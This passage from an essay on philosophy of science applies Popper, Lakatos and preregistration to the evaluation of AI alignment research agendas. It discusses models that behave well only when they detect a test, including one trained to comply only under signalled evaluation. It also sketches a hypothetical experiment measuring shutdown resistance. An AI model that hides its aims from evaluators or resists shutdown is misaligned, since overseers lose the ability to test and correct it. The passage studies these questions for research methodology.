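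This is suggestive, but Baek and colleagues measured the suspicion on programming questions, so their result does not show what models suspected in the conversations where others had seen them misbehave. Baek and colleagues also concede that a sophisticated schemer might choose to look misaligned if it distrusted the signs of a test. Evaluation awareness can now explain any result, because a model that recognises a test may behave well to hide its aims or badly to please the researchers, and a clever enough schemer may do either. Used this freely, the explanation is as unfalsifiable as Adler's theory of inferiority feelings.

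### Whether deception makes alignment unfalsifiable

The claim "this model is aligned" can be falsified, because it rules out behaviour such as sabotaging the developers' work when the model thinks nobody is looking. A well-documented case of such sabotage in real use, where nobody could blame a contrived scenario, would refute it. Some writers conclude that the claim may be unfalsifiable, because any good behaviour might be a deceptive model's attempt to win trust. That possibility does mean that passing tests cannot prove a model aligned. But it is the rival claim, "this model is deceptive and behaves well whenever it might be caught", that is unfalsifiable, at least by behaviour, since it fits every passed test and a failed test would hardly count against it. As with other untestable warnings, that does not make it false.

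*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Two hypotheses about a model are indistinguishable under a fixed, finite set of tests if they assign the same probability to every result those tests could produce. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, an aligned model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can be indistinguishable, and a perfect score shows only that the model belongs to a group containing both. To show that such test-detecting models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. Santos-Grueiro argues that tests still catch failures, but that evaluators need evidence beyond the model's inputs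 and outputs, such as its internal workings, to tell the hypotheses within the group apart.

The result depends on the test-wise model matching the aligned one exactly. If it sometimes slips, a pass carries some information, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(aligned given pass) = P(aligned) × P(pass given aligned) ÷ P(pass).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive. Aligned models pass a test 99% of the time, and deceptive ones, which usually recognise it, pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is aligned is

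0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The pass raises the probability that the model is not deceptive from 50% to 51%. If the test were harder to recognise and only 40% of deceptive models passed it, a pass would raise the probability to 71%. Reaching 71% with the easily recognised test would take 22 independent passes. The passes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test tends to recognise the others.

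A failure on the easily recognised test would be much more informative than a pass. Aligned models fail it 1% of the time and deceptive models 5%, so a failure lowers the probability of alignment from 50% to 17%. Anyone who objects that a scenario is contrived is in effect claiming that aligned models fail it far more often than 1% of the time. If a scenario puts so much pressure on models that 30% of aligned ones and 40% of deceptive ones fail, a failure lowers the probability only to 43%.

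A critic who attributes a pass to deception is making a claim about how often deceptive models pass, while a defender who blames a failure on the scenario is making one about how often aligned models fail. Both rates are hard to measure because nobody has a collection of models known to be deceptive, but researchers can find evidence about them by changing the test and seeing how the results change.

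### When an explanation is legitimate

Someone may therefore explain away an awkward result if the explanation makes a further prediction that others can check separately. The astronomers of 1919 met this standard. If a distorted mirror was to blame, a sound instrument at the same site should have shown the full shift. A second telescope there showed slightly more than the full shift. In 1979 other astronomers remeasured the suspect photographs with modern equipment and got a result that agreed with Einstein's prediction within its margin of error.

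The explanation that Sonnet 4.5 passed because it recognised the test also meets the standard. It predicts that the model will behave worse when the recognition is suppressed, when the scenarios are more realistic, and when it is in use rather than being tested. Anthropic found that suppressing the recognition brought out bad behaviour in the honeypot tests but not in the financial crime tests, and that more realistic scenarios had a small effect. It saw no surprising differences between testing and its small pilot deployments. The explanation is therefore partly right for some tests.

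The explanation "It only misbehaved because the scenario was contrived" is just as easy to check. If it is true, the bad behaviour should disappear when testers remove the pressure or offer the model an honest way out, and it should appear equally often in a harmless version such as the one about desserts. The UK AI Security Institute began this kind of work on Sonnet 4.5 by varying the main features of its scenarios to see which mattered, citing advice from Summerfield and colleagues.

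An explanation can also stop being legitimate as results come in. A critic who hears that suppression had no effect on the financial-crime scenarios may reply that the model has some other representation of being tested, which the researchers missed. If the critic can say how to find it, or which new scenario would bring out the bad behaviour, the reply is a hypothesis worth testing. But a reply the critic would give whatever the researchers found gives them no reason to change their estimate of how often deceptive models pass.

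## Lakatos's test for progressive and degenerating programmes

Researchers can check a single explanation for a failed test by asking what else it predicts. It is harder to judge a line of research that has lasted twenty years, with many failed tests and a plausible explanation for each. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such a line of research as a whole. He kept Popper's demand that scientists make risky predictions, but he thought it should apply to a series of theories rather than to each theory alone.

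### Good theories that failed tests

Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implies that nearby stars should shift slightly over the year against more distant ones, an effect called stellar parallax. Astronomers could not detect it for almost three centuries, and Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be seen. They were right, but nobody could confirm it until Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax in 1838. Newton's theory had a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. Astronomers knew this for more than fifty years and went on using the theory. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, points out that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, people rejected it only because of Einstein's.

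Lakatos thought all theories are "born refuted", because some known results conflict with them from the start. Scientists who gave up every theory that failed a test would have none left. He therefore looked at what scientists do after a failure, which becomes clear only over several versions of a theory. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls it a category mistake to describe a single theory as scientific, since only a series of theories can be scientific or unscientific.

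### The hard core and the protective belt

The theories in a series form a research programme if they share a hard core, the central claims that members decide not to give up when tests fail. Around it is the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions that members change instead. If C is the hard core and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are successive versions of the belt, the programme is the series

(C and B₁), (C and B₂), (C and B₃), …

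The core C often predicts nothing observable by itself, for the reason Duhem gave. But each full version can fail a test, and the members then replace B. Lakatos called the rule against blaming C the "negative heuristic". The "positive heuristic" is a partly worked-out plan for improving B.

In his lectures Lakatos described an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling it off course, and calculates where to look. If no telescope finds the unknown planet, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, the Newtonian may question the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos approved of this stubbornness because each new explanation gave astronomers something new to look for.

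Real astronomers have also proposed unseen planets to explain irregular orbits, with opposite results. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for it, but it does not exist. Both proposals were good science when he made them because observations could have shown either one to be wrong.

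The positive heuristic helps distinguish a planned improvement from an excuse. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun and planet circle their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and let the planets pull on one another. According to Lakatos, Newton made the early changes for theoretical reasons and must have known his first versions were false. Alignment researchers also start with cases they know are too simple, such as small models or models told to lie. If they say beforehand which simplifications they will drop and in what order, they can fairly discount an early failure. A simplification they mention only after the failure deserves more suspicion.

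In a real programme, the core may be hard to identify. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, agrees with the philosopher Alan Musgrave that scientists do not always protect a core by decree. Some Newtonians, for example, suggested changing the law of gravitation when it faced difficulties. Allan adds that Lakatos admitted a core can be reconstructed only in hindsight. Anyone judging a current agenda should therefore ask its members what they would refuse to give up, and not assume they all agree.

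### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos compared each version of a programme with the one before. A programme makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts some novel fact while keeping the successes of the previous version. It makes empirical progress if some of the novel predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it does both, and degenerating if its new versions make no novel predictions or only ones that fail. In his 1970 definition, Lakatos required each new version to lead to a discovery. In 1968 he had been more lenient, requiring every version to add something to test but allowing success to come "intermittently".

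Lakatos's standard example of progress was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley observed part of its path, used Newton's mechanics to work out the rest, and predicted when it would return. It came back on schedule after his death. Earlier astronomers might have noticed that a comet appeared at regular intervals, but no rival theory could have predicted so precisely when and where it would appear.

Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he grants that Marxists began with bold predictions: the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with each other. These predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards. They used a theory of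 imperialism to account for rising living standards, and found other explanations for the Hungarian uprising and the quarrel between Russia and China. Newtonians had protected their core just as stubbornly, but their explanations led to new facts, and Lakatos thought the Marxists' explanations never did.

### What counts as a novel prediction

Lakatos at first required a prediction to be surprising, meaning that nobody already knew the fact and neither rival programmes nor common knowledge predicted it. By that definition, Mercury's orbit did not count in Einstein's favour, because astronomers had known about it long before he explained it. This was awkward, since physicists generally regarded the explanation as a success.

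Elie Zahar, who wrote a paper on Copernicus with Lakatos, proposed changing the test so that a known fact could still be novel for a programme if no rival predicted it and nobody had devised the programme's core to explain it. For example, Mercury's orbit was already known, but Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, and the correct orbit was a by-product. Lakatos accepted the change. John Worrall, a former student of Lakatos, later emphasised whether scientists had used the fact to build the theory. If someone sets a theory's adjustable constant to whatever value gives the right orbit for Mercury, the orbit is no evidence for the theory's central ideas. People who train AI models apply a similar rule when they keep test data out of the training set.

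Kumar's lie probes, trained on several styles of speech, also worked on others. This result was novel in the sense that nobody knew it beforehand and Kumar had not used those other styles to build the probes. But most people in machine learning would expect more varied training data to help, whatever they thought of interpretability, so the result gives little reason to prefer that agenda to a rival.

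Worrall's version also weakens one of Lakatos's own examples. Lakatos helped build the Stalinist state in Hungary before it imprisoned him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. Because he designed the criterion with that case in mind, its exclusion of Marxism is weak evidence that it works.

### How long to wait

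Lakatos set no time limit on a degenerating programme's comeback, and he supported this with a case from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was 35.5, but Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving methods of purification. The chemist Jean Stas grew tired of this and concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found that ordinary chlorine contains two forms with different weights that behave identically in chemical reactions, so chemical purification could not have separated them. Lakatos thought nobody had ever had a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

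Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, saw that this patience had no limit. Defenders of any failing programme can ask "why not wait a bit longer?", as he put it in a passage quoted in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024). Feyerabend presented Lakatos with a dilemma. If the test requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, it will sometimes lead them to abandon one that would have recovered, which was Lakatos's own complaint about Popper. But if it requires nothing of them, it hardly differs from Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes".

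Lakatos replied that his test appraises programmes and does not advise scientists or funders. He thought people could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the test to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and considers Feyerabend's dilemma an open problem.

Feyerabend was right that waiting does not become irrational at any particular moment, but each year without success can still be evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound programme has a 30% chance each year of a successful novel prediction and an unsound one has a 5% chance. Someone who starts out undecided, and treats the years as independent, should believe after n years without a success that

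P(sound) = 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.7ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ).

Suppose a programme is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that each year a sound programme has a 30% chance of a success and an unsound one has a 5% chance. After five years without a success, the probability that the programme is sound is 18%, and after ten it is less than 5%. If a sound programme has only a 10% chance each year, the probability after ten years is still 37%. People who disagree about how long to wait may therefore disagree about how often a sound programme would succeed, and they can state their expectations in advance. Funders can also reduce an agenda's budget as the probability falls, without first proving that the agenda has failed.

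### Verdicts that time reversed

Lakatos believed that scientists recognise a decisive experiment only long after it happens. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment had decided between the wave and particle theories of light. Other scientists agreed only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and supporters of the particle theory had failed to make similar progress.

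Verdicts on current programmes can therefore be badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, published one on research into differences in IQ scores between groups. He argued that the programme that explained them by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large differences between generations. Heredity could not explain these, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The environmental programme, which Urbach had judged to be degenerating, took the lead.

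Lakatos always allowed that a degenerating programme could recover, so the reversal does not contradict his theory. But it shows that anyone applying his test to current research should treat the result as a forecast and track how often such forecasts are right.

### Programmes that nobody can test yet

Some programmes have neither successes nor failures. String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, and its main versions need ten dimensions, six more than anyone observes. String theorists usually suppose that the other six are curled up too small to see. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, think it can't yet be decided whether this assumption is independently testable. They also note that string theorists had derived no new testable predictions in decades of work, yet most remained convinced they were on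 the right track.

Branahl, who draws his examples from fundamental physics, proposes calling some programmes "stagnant" instead of degenerating. A programme qualifies only if no rival is doing better and its members admit that success is overdue. The obstacle must also be external, such as an experiment that costs too much, and the theoretical work must be too valuable to abandon. The last requirement is the weakest, because Branahl counts money, social support and the number of active researchers as signs of value, and a failing programme could have all of these because it is fashionable.

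Alignment researchers can reasonably say something similar, since nobody can test a method on a superhuman system that does not exist. But this excuses only the lack of that test. Researchers can still predict how a method will perform on the next generation of models and check when it arrives. An agenda that makes no such predictions is not stagnant in Branahl's sense, because nothing external prevents it from making them.

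### Counting solved problems

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave novel predictions a smaller role than Lakatos did. In 1977 he proposed judging a line of research by the number and importance of the problems it solves, weighed against its remaining anomalies and conceptual difficulties. He also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, so a young programme that has solved little may still deserve work if it is solving problems quickly. His problem-solving standard suits agendas that build things, since a working safety method is useful whether or not anyone predicted it. But critics can fairly ask what counts as one problem and who decides how important it is.

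Lakatos had already described a programme that solved many problems without making progress. In that programme, Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to solve sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more important, but he complained that Carnap's programme had come to solve mainly problems it had created itself. An alignment agenda could drift in the same way if its members kept repairing flaws in their own tools without making any model safer. Anyone who counts solved problems should therefore check whether people outside the agenda also needed the solutions.

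### Giving up without a better rival

Lakatos wrote in 1968 that there must be "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". In 1970 he specified that the better theory must predict new facts, explain everything the old theory got right, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he wanted everyone to keep a bad theory until a better one appeared. He seems to have thought it rational to give up Marxism without adopting another theory of capitalism's fate. It may also be better to have no theory than to believe one that shows every sign of being false.

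Whether an alignment agenda should be rejected before a better one exists depends on who is deciding. Researchers choosing what to work on need to compare an agenda with other uses of their time, and one that will probably fail can still be the best available. For a developer deciding whether to rely on a method, the lack of a better one is no reason to trust a system that depends on it, because the developer can decline to deploy the system.

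### Tasks named in advance

Lakatos's test needs some adapting for agendas that build things, because they produce methods more often than predictions. The closest equivalent of a novel prediction is a result on a task that researchers named before they attempted it. For the result to be novel in every sense, nobody should have achieved it already, the best rival method should fall short of it, and the researchers should not have tuned their method on that task.

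In Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude, the headline score is not novel in the last sense, because it came from the problem the copies had been working on. The later trials on mathematics, coding and Claude Sonnet 4 come closer to being novel.

The comparison with rivals is especially important in AI because models improve so quickly that many methods score higher on a newer model even when the method itself hasn't improved. An agenda therefore deserves credit only for how far it beats a simple alternative on the same model. Researchers could also choose tasks at which they were bound to succeed. Asking outsiders to estimate the chance of success beforehand would help prevent this, since a success that everyone expected is not novel.

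Since an agenda's success depends partly on its funding and staff, one missed target is weak evidence against it. A long series of missed targets is stronger evidence, particularly if the researchers had the resources they asked for.

### A worked example from brain science

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) apply Lakatos's ideas to neuroconnectionism, a current programme close to AI that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They take its core to be the claim that such networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations and how it learns. The belt contains more specific hypotheses, such as that a certain kind of network is a good model of human vision.

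Doerig and colleagues then trace how the protective belt changed. An early model of vision called HMAX resembled the brain in some respects but could not recognise objects in natural photographs. Later networks, trained on large collections of photographs, could, and activity in their layers matched activity along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Critics objected that these networks needed huge numbers of labelled images, and that they could not reproduce how neural activity changes over time because information passed through them in only one direction. Researchers answered the objection about time by adding feedback connections. They also found ways to train networks without labels, and these networks matched brain activity about as well.

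The paper lists the programme's novel predictions separately. Researchers used networks to design images that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images did. Another team used a network to work out how part of the macaque visual cortex represents objects, including areas where nobody had found a clear pattern. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the programme is "highly progressive" and that its shortcomings are "signposts, not roadblocks".

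This verdict calls for some caution because Doerig and colleagues work in the field they are judging, and their list of predictions contains only successes. Elsewhere in the paper, they do acknowledge that better performance on engineering tasks no longer makes networks better at predicting neural activity, and that by one measure the networks' agreement with the brain has been falling for years. They take this to mean that the field needs its own models and metrics, which may be right, but they don't name any result that would count as a roadblock.

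Doerig and colleagues give two replies to critics who say that neural networks do not manipulate symbols as people do. They mention research on combining networks with symbols, which is a testable response. They also argue that networks can in principle implement any symbolic system, because mathematicians have proved that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. This second reply makes the programme's core harder to test, because if it were enough to answer the objection, almost nothing discovered about the brain could show that networks were the wrong kind of model.

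Even so, the paper is a useful model for judging alignment agendas. It states the programme's core in a few lines, follows objections and responses over time, and distinguishes new predictions from explanations of old data. A stricter version would also list failed predictions and have someone outside the programme judge it.

### A procedure in four steps

The same approach can be used for an alignment agenda, as the example of lie probes shows.

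1. State the core. Write down what the agenda's members would not give up after a failure, and check that they agree. For lie probes it might be "deception leaves a trace in a model's activations that a probe can read". If members disagree, the name may cover several agendas, and each needs its own record.

2. List dated predictions. For each one, note the task, the score that would count as success, when someone made the prediction and what rivals expected. Leave out results that were already known and tasks that researchers used to tune the method. If the list is empty, the agenda is not making theoretical progress, however many papers its members publish.

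3. Record outcomes, including failures and predictions that nobody has tested. Kumar's failed prediction that a probe would carry over from one kind of deception to others belongs here. It counts against an assumption in the belt, that models represent all deception in the same way, so the core survives, but the failure stays on the record.

4. Ask whether each response to failure added or removed testable content. When Kumar's probe failed on pirate talk, a defender could have predicted that training on several styles would make it work on new ones. That would have added content, and Kumar's later result would have confirmed it. A defender could also have said that probes are meant only for ordinary speech. That removes content, though it may be honest and the probe may still be useful. "Pirate talk isn't real deception" adds nothing unless the defender says which cases are real and how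 well the probe will do on them. If the responses keep adding content and some of the new predictions come true, the agenda is progressive. If they mostly remove content, or the new predictions keep failing, it is degenerating.

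## Preregistration and experiments on AI models

A list of dated predictions is useful only if readers can trust the dates. Researchers may misremember what they expected, and a published paper usually shows only the analysis they ended up with. Preregistration deals with this by having researchers submit their plan to a service that records the date before they collect any data. They can keep the plan private until they publish.

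### What a registration fixes

A full registration states the hypothesis, the outcome that will test it, the analysis, and the rules for excluding data. Without one, researchers can measure ten outcomes and report only the one that supports their hypothesis, which is called selective reporting. They can also notice a pattern in the data and write the paper as though they had predicted it. Psychologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known".

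Trying several analyses and keeping the best one causes a similar problem. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries k independent analyses, then

P(at least one significant result) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If there is no real effect and a researcher runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because each choice of analysis can look reasonable to the person making it.

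Some hypotheses formed after seeing the data are still well tested by the same data. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of police searching a database for a match to a criminal's DNA. They have no suspect until the search finds one, but the match is strong evidence because an innocent person would almost certainly not match. The astronomers of 1919 also used the same blurred photographs to find the fault in their telescope and to test for it. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test severe if the hypothesis would very probably have done worse had it been false. Preregistration helps other people judge whether a test was severe.

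A registered report adds peer review before the experiment. Reviewers assess the question and the methods, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. This also guards against publication bias, the tendency for negative results to stay unpublished. Ordinary preregistration can't prevent that, since researchers can register a study and never write it up.

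### Evidence from psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

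These figures do not show what went wrong. Many psychologists blamed flexible analysis and selective reporting, but Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*, mentions other explanations, including the philosopher Alexander Bird's suggestion that psychologists test many false hypotheses. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments give positive results for 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If they repeat those 125 experiments, only about 66, or 53%, will give positive results again. Preregistration would not raise that rate, because the example already assumes no flexible analysis or selective reporting.

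*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) provides better evidence about registered reports. It compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. A rate of 96% is hard to believe, because it would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every experiment to be large enough to show it.

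However, nobody assigned the studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they already doubt a hypothesis, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format itself had no effect. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor in the difference but do not claim that it is the only one.

Preregistration without advance review may do less. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but some of the comparisons she cites include registered reports. A later comparison excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The average share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Registration may have encouraged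 better planning, or more careful researchers may have been more likely to register.

### Choices in an experiment on an AI agent

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. A psychologist has to recruit and pay more participants to try another version of an experiment, which limits how many versions she tries. Machine learning researchers can rerun a standard benchmark cheaply, but they have less freedom to change its questions or scoring. Someone experimenting on an AI agent can change almost anything for a few cents and see the result in seconds.

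The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistering an experiment is worthwhile when running it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to discourage people from searching for a version of the experiment with favourable results, and that preregistration can now discourage this instead. The reply is convincing when readers see only the version that worked. Horton's point is stronger when outsiders rerun the experiment with their own variations, but reviewers rarely have time to do so.

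Researchers first choose a model, its version, and how much randomness to allow in its answers. They then decide what tools and memory the agent has, how to word and order its instructions, and which scenarios to include. Afterwards they decide how to score its responses and whether to retry, exclude or count refusals. Researchers can test three models and report results from one without mentioning the other two.

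Picking the intervention strength or model layer that works best can exaggerate a result, unless researchers pick it using different data from the data they report results on. Anthropic tuned the strength of some of its interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by hand, and Heidari and colleagues reported their probe's score at each model's best layer. Both choices are defensible, and both teams disclosed them.

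To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 combinations. For each combination she calculated an index that is zero if there is no anchoring and positive if the estimate moves towards the initial number. In people it is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. In the models it ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the initial number, to more than 1. A researcher could therefore select three models from different companies, report "consistent" human-like anchoring in all of them, and appear to have checked carefully.

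Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Some of the variation may be real, since a number may shift one model's answers but not another's. Registering a single model and prompt would then give an honest answer to a very narrow question. She recognises this and suggests registering a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results, and then reporting all of them.

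Her proposed template asks for the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt. If another AI model grades the answers, the template also asks for that model's version and instructions. Researchers must name the main outcome and the statistical test, explain how they will handle refusals, and distinguish planned tests from exploration. They can also plan in stages, for example by stating that they will use harder questions if a pilot study shows accuracy above 90%.

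The most useful requirement may be that researchers disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Otherwise someone could run hundreds of versions and register the most successful one the day before running it again. Researchers could still lie about this, but the requirement would make honest ones tell readers about the search. Publishing the code is not a substitute, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show them the earlier versions.

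### An example registration

A registration for an alignment experiment can be short. The invented example below follows Summerfield and colleagues' advice to compare "shutdown resistance" with a harmless conflict between instructions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model resist shutdown more than it resists other interruptions? |
| Design | 1,000 different office tasks, each in two versions. In both, the instructions say to finish the task at all costs. Halfway through, a message tells the model to stop, either so that the computer can shut it down or so that it can start another task. |
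| Outcome | How often the model takes any further step on the original task after the message. |
| Hypothesis | This happens more often after the shutdown message, by more than 5 percentage points. |
| Decision rule | The result supports the hypothesis if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above 5 points, and counts against it if the whole interval is below 5. Anything else is inconclusive. |
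| Model | One named version at its default settings, with one run per version of each task, all in the same week. Full prompts attached. |
| Grading | A script searches the logs for further steps. Two people check 100 random logs, and grade all the logs by hand if they find more than five errors. |
| Exclusions | Leave out a task if either run ends before the message arrives. No retries. |
| Pilot work | Three wordings of the messages, tried on 20 other tasks with an older model. |
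| Exploratory | Whether the model mentions being tested, and how two other models behave. |

If the model carried on in 20% of the shutdown runs and 10% of the others, the 10-point difference would have a confidence interval of about 3 points either side and would support the hypothesis. A 6-point difference would probably be inconclusive. Critics may think 5 points is the wrong threshold, but if they read the plan beforehand, they have to object before they know which side it will favour.

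A model that recognises the experiment may behave differently elsewhere, and registering the analysis in advance does not prevent this. Even a clear result would concern one model in one kind of task, so it would at most establish a claim about a method and provide little evidence about any agenda.

### The experience of machine learning

Machine learning already has a safeguard similar to preregistration. Researchers train a model on one set of data, compare versions on a second, and use a third, the test set, only once, at the end. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not always enough. Researchers sometimes adjust a model after seeing its test score and test it again, so the score no longer shows how the model will do on new data. They may also choose the problem to suit the result. In one example, a model that predicts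 whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, largely because few posts get that many. Models that predict the number of reposts instead can explain only about 35% of the variation.

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two steps. Before training, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against their own. Before testing, they record the finished model and any changes to the plan. This lets them experiment freely during training, but they cannot redefine success without others noticing.

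In one trial, six PhD students used the form while trying to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several of them to commit to definite choices. One student decided during training that there was a better way to fill in missing answers, but kept to the registered method. Afterwards, five students saw benefits in the procedure. But when the researchers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, and two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. With six students and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether registration improves results, but it suggests that people can fill in the form without understanding its purpose.

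NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues point out that reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were done, so the workshops were testing registered reports, which are harder to run than preregistration alone because someone has to find qualified reviewers.

Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that 18 of the 20 top-ranked AI journals encouraged researchers to share code and data, but none of the 20 offered registered reports. Despite the column's title, he concluded that he could not make a case against them. He did list work they do not suit, including theory, exploratory studies and new ideas that researchers want to publish before anyone else. Most leading AI conferences also have one deadline and one round of review a year, which leaves no time to approve a plan, run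 the experiment and review the results. These obstacles would affect alignment research too, particularly tests that a company has to finish before releasing a model.

### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered a registry for AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to it, and ideally a linked journal would guarantee publication whatever they found. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also suggests that automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

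He nevertheless concluded that the idea did not seem very good. A technique's failure is weak evidence against it unless the people who tried it were competent, so someone would have to review the work, and good reviewers might have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private. Some could help people do harm, and researchers who registered such a study should not feel bound to publish it, although withholding it might itself reveal something. The registry would also need wide support, because researchers may not want to spend weeks writing up a failure for a venue that their colleagues don't respect. He preferred more modest measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and encouragement from senior researchers.

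Scher's doubts are reasonable for a registry that covers the whole field, but a single agenda could keep a much simpler record. Anyone judging whether the agenda is progressive needs to know which of its predictions failed. Its members could record this by posting dated plans for their main experiments and a few lines on each outcome. Kumar's failed prediction about lie probes shows how brief each entry could be.

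### Weak theories, loose plans and early exploration

The psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues have argued that preregistration is often irrelevant to the larger problem of weak theory. Hofman and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that people can register a poor measure or an unrepresentative set of data. Alignment researchers have many opportunities to make these mistakes. For example, Kumar's "deceptive" examples included correct answers, and preregistration would not have fixed that. Researchers who register a plan also should not get credit for showing that alignment's concepts are clear enough to test, which is a separate question.

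Other critics say that preregistered plans are often too loose to constrain anyone. For example, the plan "We will test whether the model is deceptive" leaves almost every decision open. Lakens, who worked on the comparison of registered reports, and Lisa DeBruine have proposed that researchers register code that automatically analyses the data and evaluates the result. This should be easier for AI experiments than for most others, since the prompts, the grading and the analysis are usually code already.

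Strict plans sometimes prevent researchers from using a better method they discover halfway through. Most supporters of preregistration allow changes if researchers disclose them. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* (2025), Rubin objects that a procedure open to unforeseen changes has an unknown rate of false positives, so registering it does not show how severe the test was. If an experiment costs a few dollars, researchers can solve this problem by registering the improved method and rerunning the experiment on new scenarios, but they can rarely do this after an expensive training run.

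The same approach partly answers the worry that preregistration discourages exploration. New fields depend on people noticing things they were not looking for, and it would be foolish to demand a hypothesis from someone looking inside a model for the first time. Vaccaro's template allows such work as long as researchers label it exploratory. A surprising finding then becomes the hypothesis for a registered test. The danger for a young field is that researchers keep exploring and never run that test, while others cite the exploratory finding as though it were confirmed.

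### Popper, Lakatos and the value of a date

Supporters often justify preregistration by appealing to Popper, but Rubin argues that they have borrowed Mayo's idea of a severe test and attributed it to him. Popper measured severity by comparing two probabilities:

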